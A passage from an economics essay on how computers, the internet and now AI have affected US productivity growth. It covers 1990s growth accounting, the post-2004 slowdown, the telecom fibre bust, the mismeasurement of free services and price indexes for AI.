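Oliner and Sichel used prices to measure efficiency gains among the makers. If chip prices plunge while input prices stay the same, chip makers must be getting more efficient or accepting lower profits, as AI companies may have done in the price war of 2026. Chip makers don't seem to have accepted lower profits in the 1990s, at least at Intel, the largest, whose net profit margin rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99.

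Productivity growth rose by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, from roughly 1.6% to 2.7% a year. Oliner and Sichel attribute almost half a point of that to the use of information technology and about a quarter of a point to making computers and the chips inside them. Together, these account for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Other kinds of capital added almost nothing, and the rest came from total factor productivity growth elsewhere in the economy.

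Estimates of how much computers contributed to growth depend on fairly technical choices. Oliner and Sichel estimate that the use of hardware alone added about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth in the late 1990s. They report that Jorgenson and Stiroh got 0.36, partly because those two counted the value of living in one's own home as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the economy. Karl Whelan, another Federal Reserve economist, got more than 0.8 by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them.

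A breakdown by industry also points to IT. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2005), in *Productivity, Volume 3*, sorted the US economy into 4 industries that produce IT, 17 that use it heavily and 23 others. The producers and heavy users made up about 30% of GDP but contributed half of the acceleration in growth. Jorgenson and Ho find that over the whole postwar period, IT producers made a disproportionate share of the productivity gains, but most US growth came from more workers and more capital of kinds that already existed.

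### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that the gains were confined to the computer industry. Productivity usually rises faster in a boom, when firms work their staff and equipment harder, and the late 1990s were a boom. After removing that effect and some changes in how statisticians measured prices, he estimated that all of the remaining acceleration in productivity came from making computer hardware, and none from the spread of computers through other industries.

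Oliner and Sichel agree with him about the computer makers. On Gordon's figures, these companies' output per hour grew 35.1% a year after 1995, when they accounted for about 1.5% of business output. Before that it grew 25.1% a year, and they accounted for 0.9%. The increase in their contribution is

(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) ≈ 0.3 percentage points a year.

The dispute is over how much of the rest came from a temporary boom. Gordon first estimated the underlying acceleration at 0.3 percentage points, which left no room for gains outside the computer industry. After the government revised its data in late 1999, he raised his estimate to 0.5, which left some room for them.

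Later growth also suggests that the rest was not temporary. Output per hour grew 2.7% in 2001, a recession year, and 4.3% in 2002, when a purely cyclical gain should have disappeared. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* found the largest productivity gains in the industries that used IT most heavily. That fits with computers helping their users, although industries that were already doing well may also have bought more computers.

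Gordon seems to have been right that the gains didn't last. Byrne and colleagues calculate that IT contributed less to productivity growth in 2004–12 than in the boom, and even slightly less than in 1974–95. It still accounted for more than a third of productivity growth, because the contribution from everything else had fallen too.

### Did computing itself slow down?

Perhaps productivity growth fell after 2004 because computers stopped improving so quickly. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tested this by extending Nordhaus's work to 2022. They combined benchmark results for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, with old prices from archived web pages. They also calculated the cost of computing on GPUs. Their rates are in base-10 logarithms, so their 19.5% for 2000–05 is an ordinary fall of 36%. Converted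 in the same way, their main results are:

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of CPU computing | Yearly fall in the cost of GPU computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 36% | no data |
| 2005–15 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 17% |

The 3% annual fall in prices is an average of four benchmarks. Prices rose about 15% a year on one of them and fell by an average of about 9% a year on the other three.

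Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing is not to blame for the productivity slowdown, because its price began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s, a decade after productivity growth had dropped. Their results don't really support that timing. The yearly fall in the cost of CPU computing roughly halved after 2005, a statistically significant change for three of the four benchmarks. There is also a good engineering reason for the earlier change. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power for the same area of chip. After that, higher speeds would have overheated the chips, so clock speeds stalled. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the break points in advance, so the results don't show more precisely when the change happened.

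Their conclusion probably still holds, because computers are too small a part of the economy to explain the drop in productivity growth. In natural logarithms, the cost of CPU computing fell by 0.45 a year before 2005 and by 0.21 a year after. Hardware's share of income was about 1.3%. If the fall in the cost of all business hardware slowed by the same 0.24, the cost-share rule implies a loss of 1.3% of 0.24, or about 0.3 percentage points, from yearly growth, compared with the 1.9-point fall in the growth of output per hour.

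Data from Byrne and colleagues, which also cover software and communication equipment, show a similar result. The price falls in this table are relative to prices in the rest of the business sector.

| | 1974–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: share of income | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Hardware: yearly price fall | 19.1% | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| Software: share of income | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
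| Software: yearly price fall | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Communication equipment: share of income | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Communication equipment: yearly price fall | 6.9% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Each share × its price fall, added up | 0.33 points | 0.64 points | 0.39 points |
| TFP growth in businesses that don't make IT | 0.14% | 0.94% | 0.06% |

Cheaper IT directly added about 0.3 percentage points a year more to productivity growth during the boom than before it, and its contribution fell by about a quarter of a point afterwards. One reason for the fall is that businesses shifted spending towards software, which hardly gets cheaper because programmers have to write it. By 2005–12, software accounted for more than three times as much income as hardware.

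The US also lost much of the gain from making computers. Manufacturers moved production abroad, and the share of US business output that came from making computers, chips and communication equipment fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000.

The biggest change is in the last row. In businesses that don't make IT, TFP growth rose by 0.8 points and then fell by almost 0.9, which is close to half of the whole slowdown. Growth accounting can't identify the cause. Computers caused most of the boom if companies had learned to use them well, but much less of it if companies were cutting costs or had unrelated good luck.

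### Electric motors and company habits

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for late productivity gains. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who did switch often replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved some fuel, but kept the shafts, belts and layout.

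The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, and build lighter, single-storey factories because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafts. They could also stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes required new buildings, and owners didn't tear down sound factories just to get a better layout. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

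Electricity's effect on productivity depended less on how fast its price fell than on how quickly firms could rebuild. Nordhaus notes that its price fell only 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction, compared with 47% a year for computing in the six decades after the Second World War.

*Beyond Computation* (2000), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, describes something similar with computers. A maker of medical products bought flexible, computer-controlled machines so that it could offer more variety, but the results were disappointing at first. One well-meaning worker said the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. That was good advice for the old equipment, but following it wasted the new machines' main advantage, their flexibility.

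Their later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, firms that added computers gained about what the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the extra return comes from training, new procedures and changes in who makes decisions, which take years and cost much more than the machines. However, well-managed firms may both buy more computers and grow faster for other reasons. Comparing changes within each firm removes the effect of any fixed advantage, but not of one that grows over time.

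### The productivity J-curve

If reorganising costs that much, it should also distort productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose an insurance company has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 worth of services a year. It buys new software, and ten employees spend two years redesigning how the company handles claims instead of serving customers. The new procedures then make everyone 5% more productive.

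| Year | Serving customers | Redesigning the work | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $10.5m | $105,000 | $105,000 |

The company has invested $2 million of its employees' time in procedures that bring in an extra $500,000 a year. Statisticians don't count the procedures as output, though they would have counted a new building. Measured productivity drops 10% in year 2 and jumps 17% in year 4, while true productivity is unchanged in year 2 and rises 5% in year 4. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J. The statistics also overstate TFP growth in year 4, because the company appears to get more output without any new capital.

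Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by about 16%. But the statistics understate growth only while hidden investment takes up a growing share of a firm's effort. If the insurer always kept ten people on redesign, its measured output would be too low every year, but its measured growth rate would be about right.

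The years around 2000 fit the J-curve fairly well. Businesses invested heavily in computers until the dot-com crash and then cut back. Over the next few years, TFP growth rose sharply in the industries that use IT, mainly services, as one would expect if staff had gone back to ordinary work with better systems. Growth accounts that include this kind of intangible capital also show a larger improvement than the official figures in 1995–2000 and a smaller one afterwards. However, profits had collapsed, and firms may have raised output per hour simply by cutting jobs.

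An extreme version of the idea seems less likely. Michael Kiley, at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 1999 that in every period since the mid-1970s, the disruption of installing computers had reduced US output by more than the computers added. In his model, computers would add about half a percentage point a year to growth once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel object that this treats support, training and maintenance as temporary costs, when they continue after the computers are installed.

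The J-curve can't explain most of the slowdown after 2004 either. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* calculates that businesses would have produced about $2.9 trillion more in 2015 if productivity had kept growing as it did from 1995 to 2004. To fill that gap, annual hidden investment would have had to rise by about $2.9 trillion within a decade. That is more than American businesses spent in 2015 on all the buildings, equipment and software that statisticians count.

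### How long a delay?

We can't tell from any of this when a delayed gain should arrive. In 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues expected private-sector productivity to grow about 2.5% a year over the next decade. In 2013 Byrne and colleagues suggested that the gains from mobile devices and constant connectivity might be late, as they had been with the personal computer. They forecast 1.8% a year, or about 2.5% if faster progress in IT led to more innovation elsewhere. The actual average from 2007 to 2019 was 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. The financial crisis explains some of the shortfall, though the slowdown had started before it.

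Supporters of the delay explanation can point to electricity again. In *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on Byrne and colleagues' work, Syverson shows that productivity growth also slowed partway through electrification, at roughly the same stage as the 2004–12 slowdown, and then picked up again. The pattern is encouraging, but it comes from one earlier technology, and the match depends on which year one picks as the start of the computer age.

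The same figures also fit a one-time gain that has already happened. Growth of 3.2% a year instead of 1.5% for nine years left output per hour about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish technologies that keep producing new innovations from those that raise growth only while they spread. If computers and office networks were mostly of the second kind, firms that had installed them would keep the gain but couldn't repeat it, and growth would return to its old rate.

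A second boom would support the delay explanation, but continued slow growth wouldn't refute it, because the boom could still come later. Firm-level data provide a fairer test. If the need to reorganise is holding back the gains, companies that have already reorganised should be pulling ahead of similar ones that bought the same technology and changed nothing. Share prices might also help, because investors should value a company's new procedures even if statisticians don't count them. In a 1999 paper, Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang found that the stock market valued companies' computers at far more than they cost. Their data came from before the height of the dot-com bubble, but a high share price can still reflect a monopoly or misplaced optimism as easily as better procedures.

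## What did the internet add, and do the statistics miss it?

The internet reached most American offices during the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004. It kept getting faster and cheaper afterwards, while productivity growth fell to less than half its boom rate. One explanation is that the gains continued in forms that official statistics don't count, such as free search engines and maps.

### The price of moving data

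A small network reaches the rest of the internet by buying transit, which means paying a larger network to carry its traffic anywhere in the world. Sellers charge a monthly price for each megabit per second (Mbps) of capacity. In the US that price fell from about $1,200 in 1998 to $5 in 2010, according to DrPeering's *Internet Transit Pricing Historical And Projected*. That is a 240-fold drop, or an average of 37% a year.

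The series is rough. DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* explains that the compiler asks 30 to 50 people at industry conferences for the going price, throws out the outliers and picks a figure from the middle. Most contracts are secret, so there is little other evidence for the early years. CircleID reported that the research firm TeleGeography found median prices of $10 to $14 in large US and European cities in 2008, which independently supports the series' figure of $12 for that year.

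By 2015 the median price in London was $1.00, according to ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015). *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) gives a median of $0.08 for very large connections in major US and European cities. The price has therefore fallen 15,000-fold from $1,200 over 28 years, although part of the fall is a bulk discount, since customers now buy far more capacity at once. The decline has slowed, with prices for the most common connection size falling 17% a year between 2023 and 2026.

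### Traffic did not double every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives and officials often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth a year. The US Department of Commerce published the claim in 1998 and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest network operators. A post on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers traces it to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In a talk two years later, O'Dell said that the *capacity* of the company's network doubled every four months. He measured capacity by multiplying each link's speed by its length, so a longer route raised the figure even if nobody sent more data.

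The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, showed that the popular version of the claim, a doubling every three months, couldn't have held for long. *Internet growth* starts from the end of 1994, when the main US long-distance network, or backbone, carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold over six years. At that rate, by the end of 2000 each of the world's 500 million or so internet users would have needed to move about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could move at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

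The estimates in Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* show where the claim came from.

| December of | US backbone traffic, terabytes per month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |

Between 1994 and 1996, internet traffic grew 92-fold, doubling about every 3.7 months, so the claim that it doubled every three months was roughly true for those two years. Before and after that, traffic about doubled each year. Anyone who extrapolated the three-month doubling from 1994 to 2000 would have overestimated traffic by a factor of at least 7,000.

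The yearly doubling didn't last either, though Odlyzko had expected it to continue for a decade or more. Growth on fixed lines had slowed to 50–60% a year by 2009, according to his *Internet traffic growth and implications for access technologies* (2009). By the middle of the next decade it had slowed to 20–30% in industrialised countries, as he acknowledged in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (2017). International traffic grew 24% a year from 2022 to 2026, Brodsky reports in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (2026).

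### 500 times the capacity, four times the demand

Investors who believed the 100-day claim paid for a great deal of optical fibre. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, say the boom began in 1997 and the bust in 2000, and attribute both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. So many companies were digging up the streets of Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching.

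Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the US grew about fivefold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. New equipment could also send many colours of light down one strand, which multiplied what each fibre could carry by 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold.

Demand grew only fourfold, even though internet traffic was doubling every year, because the internet made up just a tenth of the long-distance network in 1997. Telephone calls and private company lines made up the rest and grew much more slowly. Applying the 1997 growth rates for four years gives the same fourfold increase.

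| Use of the network | Size in 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The cost-share rule also applies here, with shares of volume instead of money. The network builders overestimated how fast the internet was growing, then applied that rate to the other 90% of the network.

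The 500-fold figure overstates how much money carriers wasted. A fibre carries no data until its owner installs lasers and other equipment, and carriers left many fibres unequipped. Internet traffic used 5% to 15% of fully equipped capacity, according to an estimate in Laser Focus World. Some of that capacity was unused because many competing carriers split the traffic.

Prices collapsed anyway. Gerena reports in *Beyond the Turmoil* that a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. Traffic kept growing quickly, but carriers such as Global Crossing and Williams Communications couldn't cover their debts and filed for bankruptcy. Worldwide, the industry ran up more than $1 trillion in debt and its shares lost $4 trillion, according to Noam (2006). But Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecom services was still rising and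 wireless was booming, while equipment makers suffered a crash.

Usage, revenue and productivity can move in different directions. Suppose a carrier's traffic doubles and its price falls by two-thirds. Its revenue drops by a third, and its lenders may lose everything. But the same staff now move twice as much data, so measured output per hour doubles if statisticians measure the price fall correctly. Customers benefit from the lower price. US LEC, for example, a phone company in North Carolina, expanded its 11-state network by leasing capacity that other companies' investors had paid for. The fibre that nobody used was a loss, because the work of burying it produced nothing.

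Even in the boom, sales were a poor measure of the industry's output. According to Gerena's figures, sales at telecom companies based between Maryland and South Carolina rose 57% from 1995 to 2000 while staff rose 61%, so sales per worker fell slightly. Because prices were falling, real output per worker must have fallen less than that or even risen.

Over the longer run, cheaper transit has barely increased total spending on it. DrPeering's rule of thumb is that prices fall about 30% a year and traffic grows at least 50%, which raises spending by about 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). TeleGeography's recent numbers, a 17% price fall and 24% traffic growth, imply about 3%. The two sources cover different cities and customers, but both imply a demand elasticity of around 1.15, close to the 1.2 that OpenRouter's data gave for AI tokens in late 2026. As with tokens, the true response to price is probably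 lower.

### Idle links and valuable text messages

Some of the benefit of cheaper capacity never appears as traffic. In December 1998, the Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its overcrowded link to the US. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic grew 88% a year and capacity grew 165%, so the link became emptier. Odlyzko argues that users want quick responses, and a link responds quickly when it has room to spare. He compares this to people who buy fast computers and leave them idle more than 99% of the time.

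Traffic is also a poor measure of value. Odlyzko finds that the most valuable uses tend to need the least data. Phone companies earned far more per bit from text messages than anyone earned from video. Japan had some of the best home connections in the world but much less traffic per person than the US.

AI fits this pattern. A thousand-word answer from a chatbot takes up less data than one second of high-quality video. Network operators told TeleGeography that AI had not yet caused a surge in traffic. A March 2026 study that Brodsky cites found that AI traffic was negligible next to video and social media, although it grew 90% on fixed networks in 2025. Internet traffic is therefore a poor measure of AI's use or importance.

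### Which industries gained, and why they stopped

There is no clean estimate of the internet's own effect on productivity, because firms bought internet connections, computers and software together and reorganised around all three. Industry figures still show where the combined gains were. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) divides US business into four groups: IT production, wholesale and retail trade, other industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, and industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance and construction.

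Before 2004, IT substantially boosted productivity in wholesale and retail trade, partly because firms used it to reorganise. Companies throughout the supply chain cut stocks, waste and staff. After 2004, trade's contribution to TFP growth turned negative. About two-thirds of all industries slowed down, so the cause wasn't confined to a few of them.

Byrne and colleagues also tested whether a shift towards services with slow productivity growth explained the slowdown, as Baumol's cost disease would suggest. Poorly measured industries, mostly services, increased their share of the economy by about 10 percentage points between 1987 and 2013. Holding every industry's share at its 1987 level makes almost no difference to the slowdown, partly because TFP grew faster in those services than elsewhere after 2007.

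Their preferred explanation is a one-time gain that firms had largely used up by the mid-2000s. A retailer that connects its tills to its warehouse can cut its spare stock only once. Much of the benefit of broadband and smartphones also came outside business hours, and better entertainment adds nothing to output per hour of work.

Europe gained less in the first place, according to studies reviewed by Coyle and Hampton. In the UK, labour productivity growth in information and communication more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, though it remained the fastest of any sector.

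### How free services escape GDP

GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay. If a driver who used to buy a $20 road atlas switches to a free map on her phone, GDP falls by $20, even though the new map also shows traffic. The company behind the map earns money from advertising, but national accounts treat advertising as a cost of selling something else, so a shoe company's ads show up in GDP only as part of the price of shoes.

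The larger input to these services is the user's time. Byrne and colleagues argue that browsing Facebook is like watching television or playing football with one's children. In each case, people combine something they bought with their own free time to produce something they enjoy. Economists call this nonmarket production, and GDP has never included it. On this view, the statistics treat free services correctly because they measure paid production, although many people want to know about well-being.

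In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure what GDP leaves out. They asked American Facebook users whether they would give up the service for a month in return for money. Each person saw one amount between $1 and $1,000, and the share who accepted at each amount traced out a demand curve. To discourage careless answers, the researchers promised to carry out one in every 200 choices, picked at random, and they could check whether those people stayed off Facebook.

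The median user wanted about $48 for the month in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2017 figure is roughly $450 a year. The researchers also ran larger surveys, without real payments, about whole categories of service. The median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media.

The large numbers call for caution. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and the choice about search engines was hypothetical. People were also valuing the loss of every search engine at once, so their answers are closer to the value of having any search at all than to the value of this year's improvements.

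Growth depends on how much the value rises each year. In *GDP-B*, a follow-up paper with Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, the same three economists estimated that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth since its launch in 2004. That is a lot for one company, but annual productivity growth had slowed by about 1.5 points, so free services would have needed to add the equivalent of 14 to 30 Facebooks to make up the difference.

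### The missing $2.7 trillion

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, made a calculation like the one that tested the J-curve, to find how much output would have to be missing if the slowdown were an illusion. Output per hour grew 0.711% a quarter from 1995 to 2004 and 0.330% a quarter from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. Over 43 quarters, the difference compounds to

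1.00381^43 ≈ 1.178,

so businesses would have produced 17.8% more in 2015 without the slowdown. Applied to the whole of GDP, that is $3.2 trillion a year. Syverson preferred a more cautious figure, based on productivity in the whole economy, of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every person in the country. As the slowdown continued, the gap grew. By 2018 he put it at $4 trillion, or about $12,000 a person, in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018).

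To account for the missing $8,400, the internet must have added that much uncounted value since 2004, on top of whatever GDP already missed. The survey value of search engines alone is more than $8,400, but Americans already had search engines, email and online maps in 2004. Syverson reviewed earlier estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers and found that most came to less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest, which put a generous value on the time people spend online, came to about a third.

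He also found that the slowdown happened in dozens of other rich countries and was no worse in those where digital technology mattered more. This evidence is weaker if people in all these countries used the same free services. He then calculated that if all the missing output came from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true output per hour would have risen 363% in 11 years, or about 15% a year, far more than the official figures show.

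The last test compares total income with total output. If companies pay programmers to make products and then give them away, the economy's total income should exceed the total value of what it sells. Since 2004, measured US income has exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and it came from unusually high profits, while labour income fell. Syverson doesn't think any one of the four tests is decisive, but together they make it unlikely that most of the slowdown is an illusion.

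Byrne and colleagues point out that statistics have always missed some improvements, and a constant error can't make growth appear to slow. If statisticians understated growth by 1 point every year, true growth was 4.2% in the boom instead of 3.2%, and 2.3% afterwards instead of 1.3%, so it still fell by 1.9 points. For the slowdown to be an illusion, the error must have grown by 1.9 points.

The measurement error was already large in the 1990s. Mobile phones and video recorders entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by some 80%. A government commission estimated then that the index missed quality improvements in new goods worth at least half a percentage point a year.

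Byrne and colleagues then corrected the official figures as well as they could. Official price indexes for IT investment fell 6% a year in the boom but only 1% a year after 2004, and the error in the indexes grew for some equipment. But by then American companies made much less of this equipment at home, so correcting its price adds less to US output than it does for the boom years. Other corrections, including those for faster internet access, online shopping and fracking, narrow the gap between the two periods by about 0.2 points. Together, the corrections make the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger.

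The slowdown also appeared in industries whose output is comparatively easy to measure, such as utilities and ordinary manufacturing, and free apps can't explain that. It seems fairly safe to conclude that most of the slowdown was real, and that life online still improved by more than GDP suggests.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

The same arguments now apply to AI, since many people use chatbots without paying. Collis and Brynjolfsson repeated their experiment for generative AI and reported the result in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. Users wanted an average of $98 to give up these tools for a month. For 82 million American adults over 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what AI companies earned from the same people.

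GDP was about $29 trillion that year, so $97 billion is roughly 0.3% of it. Nearly all of that value appeared within two years of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which works out to 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points a year. This is more than the estimate for Facebook, and it meets Byrne and colleagues' condition that the error must be growing, but it is small next to normal productivity growth of about 2% a year. The net gain is probably even smaller, because some of those conversations replaced free searches that users also valued.

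The estimate is for 2024, and both the models and their use have grown a lot since then. Another doubling or two would make the uncounted value hard to ignore in a measure of living standards, but it would not show that workers were producing more per hour. Baily and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of American teenagers had used a chatbot, more than half of them to look things up or for schoolwork, which isn't counted in GDP.

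### A price index for something that changes every month

For the AI that people do pay for, statisticians need a price index to separate increases in output from increases in price. The usual method compares the price of the same product in two months. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month when it went on sale in early 2023. An index that followed only that price would record no change while OpenAI kept it at $20, even though the models that subscribers could use improved greatly.

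When a new model replaces an old one, statisticians have to decide how much of the price difference reflects better quality. Statistical agencies sometimes use hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. Coyle and Hampton note that Nordhaus rejected this method for computers because the features that affect performance keep changing. The problem is worse with AI. A list of features from 2023 might have included how much text a model could read, but probably not whether it could work unsupervised on a software project for a day.

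An index can follow performance directly, as the benchmark studies do, but then the answer depends on the benchmark and the customer. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for a single science test ranged from a 1.7-fold yearly fall for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest. Suppose households spend 0.1% of GDP on AI subscriptions and the official index shows no price change. By the cost-share rule, in natural logarithms, the growth that statisticians miss each year is

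0.1% × ln(1.7) ≈ 0.05 points, or 0.1% × ln(31) ≈ 0.34 points.

The second figure would be a serious error, equal to about a sixth of normal productivity growth. But it assumes that subscribers value the improvement as much as the test scores imply. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails gains little when it gets better at graduate-level physics.

Telecommunications had a similar problem. Coyle and Hampton cite earlier research that found telecom prices had fallen significantly more than the official index showed, though how much more depended on the weights. An index that counts every bit equally is dominated by video and falls steeply, while one that weights services by customer spending gives more weight to calls and text messages and falls more slowly. A price index for AI tokens involves the same choice, because a million cached tokens in an agent's log and a few hundred tokens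 of medical advice may be worth very different amounts.

Statisticians may also add AI to their price index too late. If its price falls fivefold a year and they add it two years after people start buying it, they miss a 25-fold fall. Low initial spending on a product limits the resulting error in measured GDP, but AI spending has grown much faster than spending on the first mobile phones did.

A bad price index distorts GDP less when businesses buy AI from each other. Byrne and colleagues explain this for computer chips. Nearly all chips go into other products, so they affect GDP only through exports and imports. Suppose a law firm buys AI services, and the official index misses most of the fall in their price. Statisticians then underestimate how much AI the firm used and how much its supplier produced. The supplier looks less productive than it is and the law firm looks more productive,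 by amounts that roughly cancel out in the national total. Most spending on AI tokens is by businesses buying from other businesses in this way. The errors that reach GDP come from sales to households, exports, and AI that companies record as an investment.

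## Has AI raised productivity so far?

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, and AI may be one of the causes. In experiments, workers often finish tasks faster with AI, but most companies still report no effect on their overall productivity. National statistics can't show whether AI contributed, because they measure output per hour, not why it changed.

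### The newest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 8 December 2026 that US output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, up from its first estimate of 3.6%. The figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and non-profit organisations.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | 3.2% |
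| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9% |

Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. Over almost seven years, that has left output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But 2.3% is barely above the average since 1947 and well below the rate during the boom that began in 1995. ChatGPT also wasn't released until November 2022, about three years into the period.

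We can learn very little from a single quarter's productivity growth. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. In the third quarter, output grew at an annualised 4.9% and hours stayed the same, so productivity also grew at about 4.9%. Annualising a quarterly figure multiplies any error in it by about four. If statisticians overestimate one quarter's output by 0.5%, the published growth rate will be about 2 percentage points too high.

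The December revision was a bit smaller than that. New data raised output growth by 1.2 points and lowered growth in hours by 0.1 points, together about 0.3% of one quarter's output. Mutikani (2026) of Reuters reports that the government had by then raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Before the revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) put full-year growth in output per hour at 2.1%. The revised figure was only slightly higher, at 2.4%.

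Productivity growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Output per hour grew at a 2.1% rate in the second quarter, while the full-year figure implies an average of only about 1.3% in the two quarters before that.

Productivity depends on hours worked as well as output. Employers added an average of just 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, according to Mutikani, so businesses produced a lot more with about the same staff. New technology can make that possible, but so can a busy period. A restaurant with ten employees might serve 100 meals on a quiet evening and 120 on a busy one. Its output per hour rises 20%, even though it works the same way on both evenings.

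The recent growth must have come from outside manufacturing, mainly from services, because manufacturing output per hour fell 0.1% over the year to the third quarter and has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019. AI that helps with office work should have its effect in services, but the pandemic also changed working habits most there.

Output per hour grew by over 2% in the US in 2025 but barely rose in the eurozone and the UK, according to IPE's *Macro brief*. European companies can rent the same models at about the same prices, so the price of AI can't explain the difference. They may be slower to put it to use. *Rewiring Europe* (2026), from the Productivity Institute, attributes Europe's slow growth to the slow spread of new technology between firms and to low investment in intangible assets, which limits how much firms can gain from that technology. It finds slow growth within most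 European industries, so the mix of industries is not the main cause. But Europe was falling behind before chatbots existed, so the 2025 gap is weak evidence for or against an effect from AI.

### Building AI and using AI

Spending on AI data centres raises GDP, and companies that use AI may also raise it by producing more. The data centre spending would count towards GDP even if AI turned out to be useless.

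GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, the amount spent on American construction, engineering and parts. VoxEU's *From AI investment to GDP growth* (2026) finds in the national accounts that technology investment adds to US growth, but that a sizeable part of the money goes abroad.

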